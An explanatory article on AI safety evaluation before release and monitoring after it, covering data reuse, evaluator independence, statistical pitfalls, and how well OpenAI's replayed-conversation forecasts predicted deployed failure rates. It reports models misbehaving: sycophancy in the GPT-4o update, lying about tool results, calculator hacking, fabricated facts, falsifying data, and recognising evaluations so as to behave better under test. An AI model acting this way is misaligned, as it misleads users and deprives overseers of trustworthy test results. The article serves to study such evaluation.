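# Pre-release tests and deployment monitoring of AI: reusing safety data and keeping evaluators independent

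## What do tests before release and monitoring after release each record?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models gather evidence about safety both before and after release. In pre-release evaluation, the developer gives the model questions and tasks and uses the scores to decide whether to release it, and with what restrictions. In deployment monitoring, the developer collects and reviews data on how the released model behaves with real users. Businesses that build a model into their own products often monitor it too. Both activities are expensive, and data from each could be useful for the other. Test scores might indicate how the model will behave in use, and conversations from real use might become the next test. Whether such reuse is sound depends largely on how each set of data was produced.

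The boundary between testing and monitoring is not sharp. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system is at least partly in operation. It treats any measurement in that period as monitoring, including evaluation, so a planned test of a model already on the market would count. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) also places the two activities on a continuum. For reusing data, the most important distinction is between inputs selected by a tester and inputs from people using the product for their own purposes.

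Developers need both kinds of evidence. Tests before release can identify certain classes of failure, but according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), they cannot fully predict how a system will behave in complex social and technical surroundings. Rao and colleagues add that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that some models can detect a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. But if developers relied on monitoring alone, the public would have to discover every failure.

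### Before release: 2,000 hard prompts

Suppose a company is about to release the second version of Tern, a fictional chat assistant. One of the company's worries is that Tern will recommend a harmful dose of a common medicine. To test for this, staff assemble 2,000 prompts, chosen because they are likely to cause mistakes. For example, a parent gives a child's weight in pounds but writes kilograms, a patient confuses two drugs with similar names, or a user insists over several messages that a doctor has already approved a dangerous dose.

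Testers choose hard prompts because a random sample of conversations would rarely contain an uncommon failure. Suppose that in ordinary use Tern recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who drew 2,000 conversations at random would expect 2,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.02 failures, and about 98 in 100 such samples would contain none. On the 2,000 hard prompts, Tern fails 60 times, and the company learns which traps work. That 3 percent failure rate applies only to those prompts and is 3,000 times the rate in ordinary use.

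*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the tests in use across the industry as a mix of synthetic prompts, prompts written by people and prompts from real traffic, selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Developers also practise red-teaming, in which people try to get round a model's safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questions. Tests that use single prompts miss some failures. As Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a model may respond properly at first and give harmful information only after the user has reframed the request several times.

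Because the company chose the prompts, it can also decide in advance what counts as a right answer. For Tern, a pharmacist writes down the safe range for each prompt before the test begins, and each reply is then labelled safe or dangerous. Labelling thousands of replies by hand is slow, so developers often use software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) deals with tests in which a program, often a language model, grades the replies. The program makes mistakes, but staff can check its labels against the pharmacist's safe ranges.

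A test score applies to the version and settings tested. A product like Tern consists of the trained model, a system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation) and often classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories and can block some of them). Changing any of these may change the score. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Results improved on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two products that share one model, and Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. The company behind Tern tests a late version without a classifier,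 so the 60 failures include some that the finished product would have blocked.

After a pre-release test, the company has a full record: the prompt, the answer key, the reply, the grader's verdict and the version number. It can store this record for as long as it likes because no customer took part.

### After release: 10 million conversations a month

Once Tern is public, its users choose the inputs. They hold 10 million conversations a month, and very few concern medicine. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) examined real traffic of this kind by using AI assistants to summarise one million Claude conversations, so that no person needed to read them. Coding, writing and research were the most common uses, and the topics ranged from hairstyles to software tools. The mix differed by language. Conversations in Japanese, for example, were about elder care more often than was typical.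 A developer does not control this mix, which can change with the season, the news or a new group of customers.

At a failure rate of one in 100,000, Tern now recommends a dangerous dose about 100 times a month. Nobody has written correct answers to check these conversations against. Users can press a thumbs-down button, but a user who asked about a dose probably did not know the right answer and may not notice a wrong one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists scarce labels among the main obstacles to monitoring in medicine. It distinguishes detecting a change in a hospital's patients, which the hospital can often do from the inputs alone, from detecting a fall in the model's performance, which usually requires somebody to establish the correct outputs.

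Staff cannot read 10 million conversations, so the company runs a classifier over them. Suppose it catches 80 of the 100 dangerous replies and wrongly flags one in 200 harmless conversations. Of the roughly 50,000 conversations it flags each month, 80 are real failures, or about one in 625. Reviewers who check 1,000 flagged conversations at random would expect to find one or two dangerous replies. The 20 that the classifier missed are not among the flags. The monthly count of confirmed failures therefore depends on the classifier and the size of the review team as well as on Tern.

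Published research uses classifiers in the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with Claude might disempower the user, sampled 1,499,397 interactions from one week in December 2025. Screening selected 110,233 of them (7.35 percent) for further analysis, and automated classifiers processed the transcripts without human review of the raw text. Large samples still have gaps. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, using another OpenAI model as the grader, but included only users who allowed the company to use their data for improving models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with a file attached, and they warn that their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

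The deployed product also differs from the one tested. Tern now runs with its system prompt and its blocking classifier, and the company may change either during the month. Unless each record includes a version number, one month's count can cover several versions of the product without distinguishing them.

Which of these records survive depends on what the company has promised its customers. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a user of its consumer products deletes a chat, the company removes it from its storage systems within 30 days, but it keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback for five years. Rules like these preserve suspected failures longer than ordinary conversations that users delete, so an analyst who comes back a year later may find the failures without the traffic they came from. Lin,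 Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a company that does not record the extent and conditions of use from the beginning may never recover that information.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default of keeping prompts and replies for its most capable models for at least 30 days, including those from business customers, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, and human review goes through a controlled process, for example after a flag. Many businesses want no retention at all, and Anthropic now temporarily offers eligible customers this option for its Fable models, while its live classifiers continue to check all traffic. CX Today's *Anthropic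 Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI has announced a system for safety monitoring without keeping prompts and outputs. Under such arrangements, a flag may be the only record left, so no one could re-examine the conversation that triggered it.

### Four purposes

A sample that suits one purpose can be useless for another. If the company wants to find the limit of a capability, such as whether Tern could plan a complicated drug regimen at all, the tester chooses the hardest cases, supplies the best available instructions and tools, and lets the model try many times. One genuine success in fifty attempts shows that the ability exists, and the proportion of hard cases in the sample matters little.

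To estimate how often a failure occurs, by contrast, the company needs conversations that represent ordinary use, a count of the failures among them, and a count of all the conversations in which a failure could have occurred. Neither the 2,000 hard prompts nor a folder of flagged chats provides that last count.

Detecting incidents doesn't require knowing how common they are. One credible report of a poisoned child justifies action, whatever the monthly rate, and the company needs to search quickly and broadly. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio in this way to find coordinated attempts at abuse and to watch for unforeseen problems during launches of new capabilities and major world events.

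Engineers who want to improve the model look for the widest possible variety of failures they can learn from. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) treats improvement as central to monitoring and says that monitoring findings must feed back into the requirements, training and evaluation priorities of the next version. The US military has a separate term, "developmental test", for tests used to find and fix faults while a system is still being built.

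In practice these purposes overlap. Williams and colleagues say that current pre-release tests leave stress-testing a model in rare situations "intertwined" with learning how often it will misbehave in use. In draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. Lin and colleagues accept that logs and incident reports from real use are valuable for detecting incidents, debugging and improvement. They object to treating the same data as evidence for a different claim without checking that the measurement supports it.

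### Test items, results and records

"Reusing the data" can mean three things. One is turning material from real use into test items, which are the questions or tasks that a tester gives a model. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, consists of prompts from real conversations that led a model to misbehave. OpenAI says that many of its traditional evaluations come from such conversations.

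Results are scores or failure counts. A developer reuses a result when it uses the deployed model's failure rate as the forecast for the next model. Williams and colleagues included this method in their study as a simple baseline.

Records are the transcripts and logs that a test or real use produces. In the same study's main method, researchers took conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They could then check the new replies for misbehaviour before release.

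Reusing each kind of data carries a different risk. Engineers may have trained the new model on old test items. Failure rates don't identify users, but they can mislead anyone who forgets which prompts or flags produced them. A transcript of a conversation about medicine may contain someone's medical history.

### Three senses of independence

Test data are independent if they share no instances with the data used to build or tune the system and did not guide its design. If Tern's engineers train the model on the 2,000 prompts and then run the test again, a better score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) advised the US Defense Department to divide the work among three parties: a developer who designs the model, an evaluator who tests it on data the developer has not seen, and an operator who monitors it in use. Once a developer has received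 the test data, even just to run the test and report the score, the laboratory considers the data no longer unseen and advises against using them in future tests. NIST (2026) applies the principle in a new programme that tests volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment.

An evaluator is independent when the developer does not control its criteria, access, pay or publication of findings. An outside laboratory could write prompts for Tern that no engineer has seen and still not be independent if the company pays its fee and can veto its report. Access is the hardest of these conditions to meet after release. OpenAI states that outside evaluators generally cannot see evidence from real usage, because user conversations are private and AI laboratories usually cannot share them. Lin and colleagues note that the party with the fullest data often has the greatest stake in the conclusion.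 They would still include the operator, because a serious evaluation often needs its data, but they ask for open methods, outside audits and independent replication.

An analysis is independent of the outcome when the analysts fix their methods and predictions before they see it, so that it cannot influence their choices. Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they inspected the figures from real use, though they disclose that the forecasts included a change to their software made after the model's release. This gave the analysis some independence, but the evaluators themselves were not independent, because they were OpenAI employees studying the company's own model with its own data.

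When Tern's owner plans a third version, it may want to add the dangerous replies from last month's traffic to the next test, quote the 3 percent figure to a regulator, or let an outside laboratory read the transcripts. It then has to decide which of these reuses are sound and who must be independent of whom.

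## When does a result gathered for one purpose answer a different question?

If Tern's owner quotes the 3 percent failure rate from its test on hard prompts to a regulator, the regulator may take it as the share of all conversations in which Tern endangers someone. The regulator would be misinterpreting the number, even though the company ran the test properly and counted the failures correctly.

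Educational testers have worked on this problem for decades. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of a score's meaning, not of the test. Whether that meaning holds for other people or in another setting is, in his view, an empirical question that is never fully settled. He applied this to every way of recording consistent behaviour, including portfolios and work samples, so it covers a count of flagged conversations as well as an exam mark. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, produced jointly by the American Educational Research Association and other bodies, makes anyone who reinterprets a score responsible for justifying the new interpretation and, if necessary, collecting new evidence for it. For example, evidence that a mathematics exam places pupils in the right course does not show that their marks are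 a fair way to judge their teachers.

Messick identified two main threats to validity. A test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of what it should measure, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant, as when weak readers do badly on a test of subject knowledge. AI tests can have both problems. A dose test written entirely in English is too narrow to support a claim about all of Tern's users, and if the grading program marks down long replies, the score partly measures length.

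### Conditions for carrying a result over

A test result applies most directly to real use, and a result from real use to testing, when the system, its safeguards and the outcome measure are the same, the analyst knows how the inputs differ, and people tried about equally hard to draw out the behaviour in both settings.

Developers do not always meet the condition about versions. Several scores in OpenAI's safety report on o1 were worse than those of the earlier preview model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, concluded that OpenAI had apparently not tested the version it released. An analyst can sometimes correct for a known difference between the tested and released systems. Tern's test ran without the blocking classifier, but the company can pass the 60 dangerous replies through the classifier afterwards. If it blocks 45 of them, 15 remain, and the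 failure rate on the test prompts falls from 3 percent to 0.75 percent. That figure assumes that users do not rephrase blocked requests.

The outcome measure can change without anyone noticing. A pharmacist's verdict, a classifier's flag and a user's thumbs-down measure different things. A rate per reply also differs from a rate per conversation. If 1 percent of replies are bad and failures are independent, about 9.6 percent of ten-reply conversations contain at least one bad reply. Developers also correct scores and revise tests. In September, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because of a misconfiguration. The same day, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone comparing Astra with another model has to check that both were tested on the same version.

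The effort put into a test affects its result because many behaviours appear only occasionally. If a model succeeds at a task in 2 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see nothing, while one who tries 50 times has a 64 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Better tools and instructions can also raise the success rate per attempt. A negative result from a hurried test is therefore little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Likewise, the success rate of an expert team with a week to spare poorly predicts what ordinary customers will encounter.

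The inputs can differ, as long as the analyst knows how they differ and can correct for it. How much a mismatch matters depends on whether the question is about what a model can do or how often it does it.

### Capability and frequency

One genuine success proves that a model has a capability, even if many other attempts failed, but the tester has to rule out a false success. Messick describes examinees who answer correctly because the question contains an unintended clue or because they already know the passage. Similarly, a model may answer correctly because the answer was in its training data.

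What a test result shows depends on the conditions of the test. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This describes what a well-equipped user could achieve, but it doesn't estimate how often customers will try, or how often they will get past the protections that OpenAI strengthened for the release.

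The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence. Suppose a month passes without any report of Tern helping someone plan a poisoning. Perhaps nobody asked, or people asked clumsily. The classifier may have blocked the replies, or the monitoring may have missed them. Tern may also be incapable of helping. Only this last explanation would justify removing the safeguards, and the monthly count would be zero under any of them.

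A confirmed incident can settle a question about capability. In one respect it is better evidence than a success in the laboratory, because it shows what the product can do with its safeguards in place. Investigators still need to find out how much of the skill came from the user, who might be, for example, a pharmacist who corrected Tern's errors along the way.

It is harder to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use from a test designed to find failures. In its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI gives results on Production Benchmarks, a set built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI had good reason to make the set difficult. It explained in its report on GPT-5 that recent models had become almost perfect on its older standard set, which therefore no longer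 showed small changes in safety. Results on a test that every model passes may still be closer to the failure rate in ordinary use than results on a hard test.

Some methods search automatically for a prompt that produces a particular failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such a search can find cases too rare to ever occur in practice. It can also miss real dangers if it searches among the wrong prompts.

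### Correcting for a different mix of inputs

When the test and real use contain the same types of input in different proportions, an analyst can correct for the difference by weighting each type's failure rate by its share of real use:

rate in use = sum over all types of (failure rate for the type × share of the type in use)

Suppose an assistant fails on 4 percent of coding requests and 0.2 percent of chat requests. In a test with equal numbers of each, its overall failure rate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 2.1 percent. If only 10 percent of real use is coding and the rest is chat, the same assistant's expected failure rate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.58 percent.

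Each topic's share of conversations has to come from real use, but measuring it is much easier than finding failures, because a tool such as Clio can sort conversations by topic without anybody deciding whether each reply was correct. The monitoring data then supply only the weights, which is simpler than merging failures from tests and monitoring into one estimate.

Demographers have made adjustments of this kind for about a century. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) examines what justifies them. In the paper's example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's average effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the Los Angeles effects across age groups, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers in that group. For AI, the groups are types of request, and the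 analyst has to assume that the model fails at the same rate on, for example, users' coding requests as on coding requests in the test.

Pearl and Bareinboim then change the example so that the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skill has no influence on the treatment and is only a rough sign of age. If New Yorkers are older than Angelenos with the same level of skill, they may respond differently to the treatment, and weighting by skill will give the wrong answer.

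"Coding" can be a misleading label in the same way. Suppose that 90 percent of the coding requests in the test were long repairs, which fail 4.4 percent of the time, and 10 percent were short scripts, which fail 0.4 percent of the time. Together they produce the 4 percent rate. If the proportions are reversed in real use, coding requests fail only 0.8 percent of the time. The overall rate is then 0.26 percent, not the 0.58 percent that the formula gave with the broader category. Splitting coding requests by length would correct the estimate, but an analyst first has to suspect that length matters.

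Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that statistics alone cannot show which adjustment is correct, because two situations can produce identical data and still require different formulas. The analyst also needs to know why the populations differ. They exclude from their analysis differences that researchers create by selecting samples according to different criteria, usually called selection bias. Tern's hard prompts create this kind of difference, so weighting by topic will not turn the 3 percent into a rate for medical conversations.

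The formula also has a gap for any type of use that the test left out. Suppose 10 percent of use is coding, 85 percent is chat, and the other 5 percent is photographs of prescriptions, which nobody tested. Coding and chat contribute 0.57 percentage points to the overall rate. The photographs could contribute anything from 0 to 5 points, so the total could be anywhere from 0.57 to 5.57 percent. Testing even a few hundred photographs would narrow that range considerably.

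Weighting cannot help if the model behaves better because it has detected the test. All the failure rates in the formula may then be too low, and adding more prompts of the same artificial kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports an example from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less often than OpenAI's Sol model but was substantially more likely to recognise, in its own reasoning, that it was under evaluation. We cannot tell from these two findings whether Astra is more honest or behaved well because it recognised the test.

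### Why an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms

Test results for a monitor can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a company builds a classifier that catches 95 percent of conversations that violate its rules and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It tests the classifier on a set in which half the conversations are violations, then uses it on real traffic, where one in 10,000 is.

| | Balanced test | Real use |
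|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violations | 5,000 | 100 |
| Violations flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 50 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99% | 0.9% |

Statisticians call the last line precision. It drops sharply because real traffic contains far more harmless conversations, each with a small chance of a false alarm. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to slightly less than 0.01 percent.

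The calculation assumes that the classifier has the same detection rate and false-alarm rate in both settings, which may be optimistic. Violations staff write for a test are often more blatant than those of users trying to avoid detection, and harmless conversations can be odd in ways that staff did not anticipate.

To estimate the number of rare violations by subtracting expected false alarms from the number of flags, a company needs an extremely accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate. If it assumes 1 percent and the true rate is 1.05 percent, it will estimate about six violations in every 10,000 conversations when there is only one. Reviewing a random sample of flagged conversations avoids that error, but leaves out the violations that the classifier missed.

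### How much a test without failures can rule out

Suppose the company draws 3,000 conversations at random from Tern's traffic, gives the new version the same prompts and finds no dangerous replies. The failure rate is probably low, but the company cannot conclude it is zero. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

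If 3,000 trials produce no dangerous replies, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such replies is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. At that rate, 10 million conversations a month would produce 10,000 dangerous replies. The true number may be far smaller, but the test cannot rule out 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure.

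The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts consist of 100 rewordings of each of 30 scenarios, and Tern treats every version of a scenario alike, the company has in effect run 30 trials, and the upper bound is almost 10 percent. A grader that misses one failure in five also weakens the result, raising the bound for 3,000 independent trials from 0.1 to 0.125 percent. The same limits apply to monitoring, so reviewers who find no violations in 3,000 randomly selected conversations have no more certainty than the testers.

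A clean result on hard prompts is more reassuring if the prompts really are harder than ordinary inputs. If the model fails on ordinary inputs no more often than on the test prompts, the test's upper bound on the failure rate also applies to ordinary use. This reasoning does not cover the photographed prescriptions, which might be harder than anything the testers wrote.

Jones and colleagues tried to learn more from each prompt. A single reply either contains the unwanted behaviour or does not, but a prompt that produces a safe reply today may have a small chance of producing a dangerous one tomorrow. They estimated this chance, which they call the elicitation probability. If the prompts in use have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one bad reply is:

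1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If each of 10,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent, even though no individual prompt looks dangerous.

Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The researchers therefore put the probabilities on a logarithmic scale, fitted a straight line to the ten highest in a small test, and extended the line to predict the highest probabilities in a larger set. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. In 86 percent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and in forecasts of the worst prompt, the method underestimated 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

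These experiments simulated deployment with prompts written by a language model, and the larger sets of prompts were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the prompts in the test and in use came from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Their method can extend a test to many more prompts of a similar kind, but a new kind of prompt requires a new test.

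### Does the original purpose matter?

A company could avoid all these calculations by adopting a strict rule of using data only for their original purpose. (Data protection law has a separate purpose rule, meant to protect the people in the records.) The strict rule makes some sense because the purpose of a test influences which prompts testers choose, what they count as a failure and how hard they try, and an analyst who finds the data two years later may know none of this.

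One reply is that purpose matters only through the choices it led to. Two teams at Tern's company might each draw 5,000 conversations at random from the same month and ask pharmacists to grade them by the same standard, one team to find bugs and the other to estimate the failure rate. Both samples would be equally good evidence of the failure rate, and it would be wasteful to discard the first because the team that drew it was looking for bugs.

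But real bug hunters would probably stop once they found a bug. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 percent, and a team reads conversations until it finds the first failure. Somebody later estimates the rate by dividing one by the number of conversations read. If the failure was in the third conversation, the estimate is 33 percent. Over many such searches, the estimates would average about 4.7 percent, nearly five times the true rate. A statistician can correct for this if they know when and why the team stopped, but may not realise a correction is needed if they have only the graded conversations.

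The reply is therefore right in principle, but it depends on records that many teams do not keep of how they selected the inputs, what they discarded, which version they tested and why they stopped. The strict rule is a reasonable precaution when those records are missing, but when they exist it gives up useful evidence for no clear benefit. Pearl and Bareinboim make a related complaint that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because warning about possible problems looks prudent, while stating the assumptions that would justify a conclusion invites criticism. Similarly, a company that refuses all reuse of its data can avoid saying which assumption it doubts.

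It is better to plan a test for several uses from the start than to reconstruct its design afterwards. Miller (2025), in *Then What?*, recommends this for US defence projects that move too quickly to have a formal test strategy. He argues that experiments measuring a system's performance can also show whether troops could use it in operations. One of his examples is an experimental scope for Marine rifles. It addressed specific problems in the field, but it ran on batteries, and having to carry spares ruled it out for individual riflemen. An accuracy trial could have revealed this with almost no extra work if someone had asked what the riflemen would need to carry.

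## How well have pre-release tests of AI models predicted behaviour after release?

To find out whether a test predicts behaviour, someone has to compare measurements of that behaviour from before and after release. OpenAI has described one failure that its tests missed. It has also published numerical forecasts for several models and the rates it later found in use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

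On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

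OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of questions. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The only warning came from expert testers, who chat with each model before release. Some said this one felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and later called that "the wrong call".

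The offline tests were too narrow, which is the first of Messick's two threats to validity. The A/B test's inputs were as realistic as possible because they came from real users, but the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people who enjoy flattery tend to give it a thumbs-up. The update had also added such ratings to the signals used in training, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI had used the same kind of rating in both training and testing, recruiting new users for the A/B test would not have fixed the problem.

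OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good. It proposed an early trial phase for volunteers before some releases. Neither account gives the rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so the size of the error is unknown.

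### Forecasting failures by replaying conversations

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, using a method they call deployment simulation, a successor to what OpenAI earlier called production evaluations. The new model rewrites replies chosen at random from recent conversations with the current model. An automated audit searches the rewritten replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind of failure they want to track, the researchers fix a set of grading instructions, and another model applies them to every rewritten reply. If 20 replies in 100,000 fail, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

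The inputs are ordinary, the outcome measure stays the same, and nobody tries especially hard to provoke a failure. Because the sample is random, the analysts don't need to reweight the types of request, as long as people use the new model much as they used the old one.

The study covered 20 kinds of failure. The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance and applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across all three models, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are hundreds of times more common than others and tend to remain so from one model to the next, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about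 7 or 15.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
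| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, which covers lying about tools: misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. The replay correctly predicted that the rate would triple. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor would have missed this increase, but it would have been much more accurate than the replay for fabricated facts.

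The replay was more accurate than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and a statistical test planned in advance found no evidence that it was better on average. It did better on large changes, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to predict these large changes, but nobody knows before release which kinds of failure will have them.

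### Replayed conversations against hard prompts

Williams and colleagues also compared the replay with the hard prompts in OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, across nine kinds of banned content and three releases, or 27 changes. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate of banned content would rise or fall in 20 of them, and the hard prompts in 16. Among the 13 changes of at least a factor of 1.5, the replay was right 12 times. The hard prompts were right seven times, wrong three times, and gave no prediction three times, because the models never failed the prompts about extremism. In use, extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

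A perfect score could be just as uninformative. On hard prompts about non-violent crime, GPT-5.2 failed 7.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 never failed, but in real use the failure rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

The evidence that replay predicts rates better than hard prompts is weaker than these examples suggest. The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, and replay's small advantage in those could plausibly have been due to chance (p = 0.13). They then improved the software and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which gave a clear advantage (p = 0.006). After looking, they corrected an error that had made the hard prompts seem less accurate than they were. The final figure is p = 0.047, and the researchers caution against treating it as confirmation. They deserve credit for publishing all three figures, since the second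 alone would have looked much more convincing.

### Why some forecasts missed

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates. It did not do so for the largest errors, so the main problem was the replay itself rather than a change in what users asked. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from that used to run ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without this mismatch. Forecasts for later models are needed to test whether the fix works that well.

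The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, which is concerning after the GPT-4o episode. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges did not meaningfully improve the estimates, so the method's use of a single reply may not explain the error, even though users become dependent over many exchanges.

A replay can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran their audit on simulated conversations. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the failure was fairly common. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

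Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time when the imitator had these aids, which is close to guessing, and 11.6 percent of the time when it did not. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its failure rates were similar to those in the original sessions. These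 results show that the imitation was realistic, but they do not show that it can forecast a new model's behaviour.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its scaffold, the instructions and software built around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds each, and changing the scaffold had markedly different effects on different models. The study's 180 transcripts are too few to show how often this happens, but the result gives businesses a reason to test their own products even if the model's developer has tested the model thoroughly.

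Old conversations can still help predict how a model will behave after release. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection made in 2023 and 2024 with users' consent. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. However, the WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely related to agents. WildChat contains mostly short chats, so it has few situations where a model could misuse a tool or falsely claim to have finished a long task.

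### Can models tell a test from real use?

Another advantage of conversations from real users is that they do not look like tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits Needham and colleagues with introducing the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025, when they showed that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts resembling real use.

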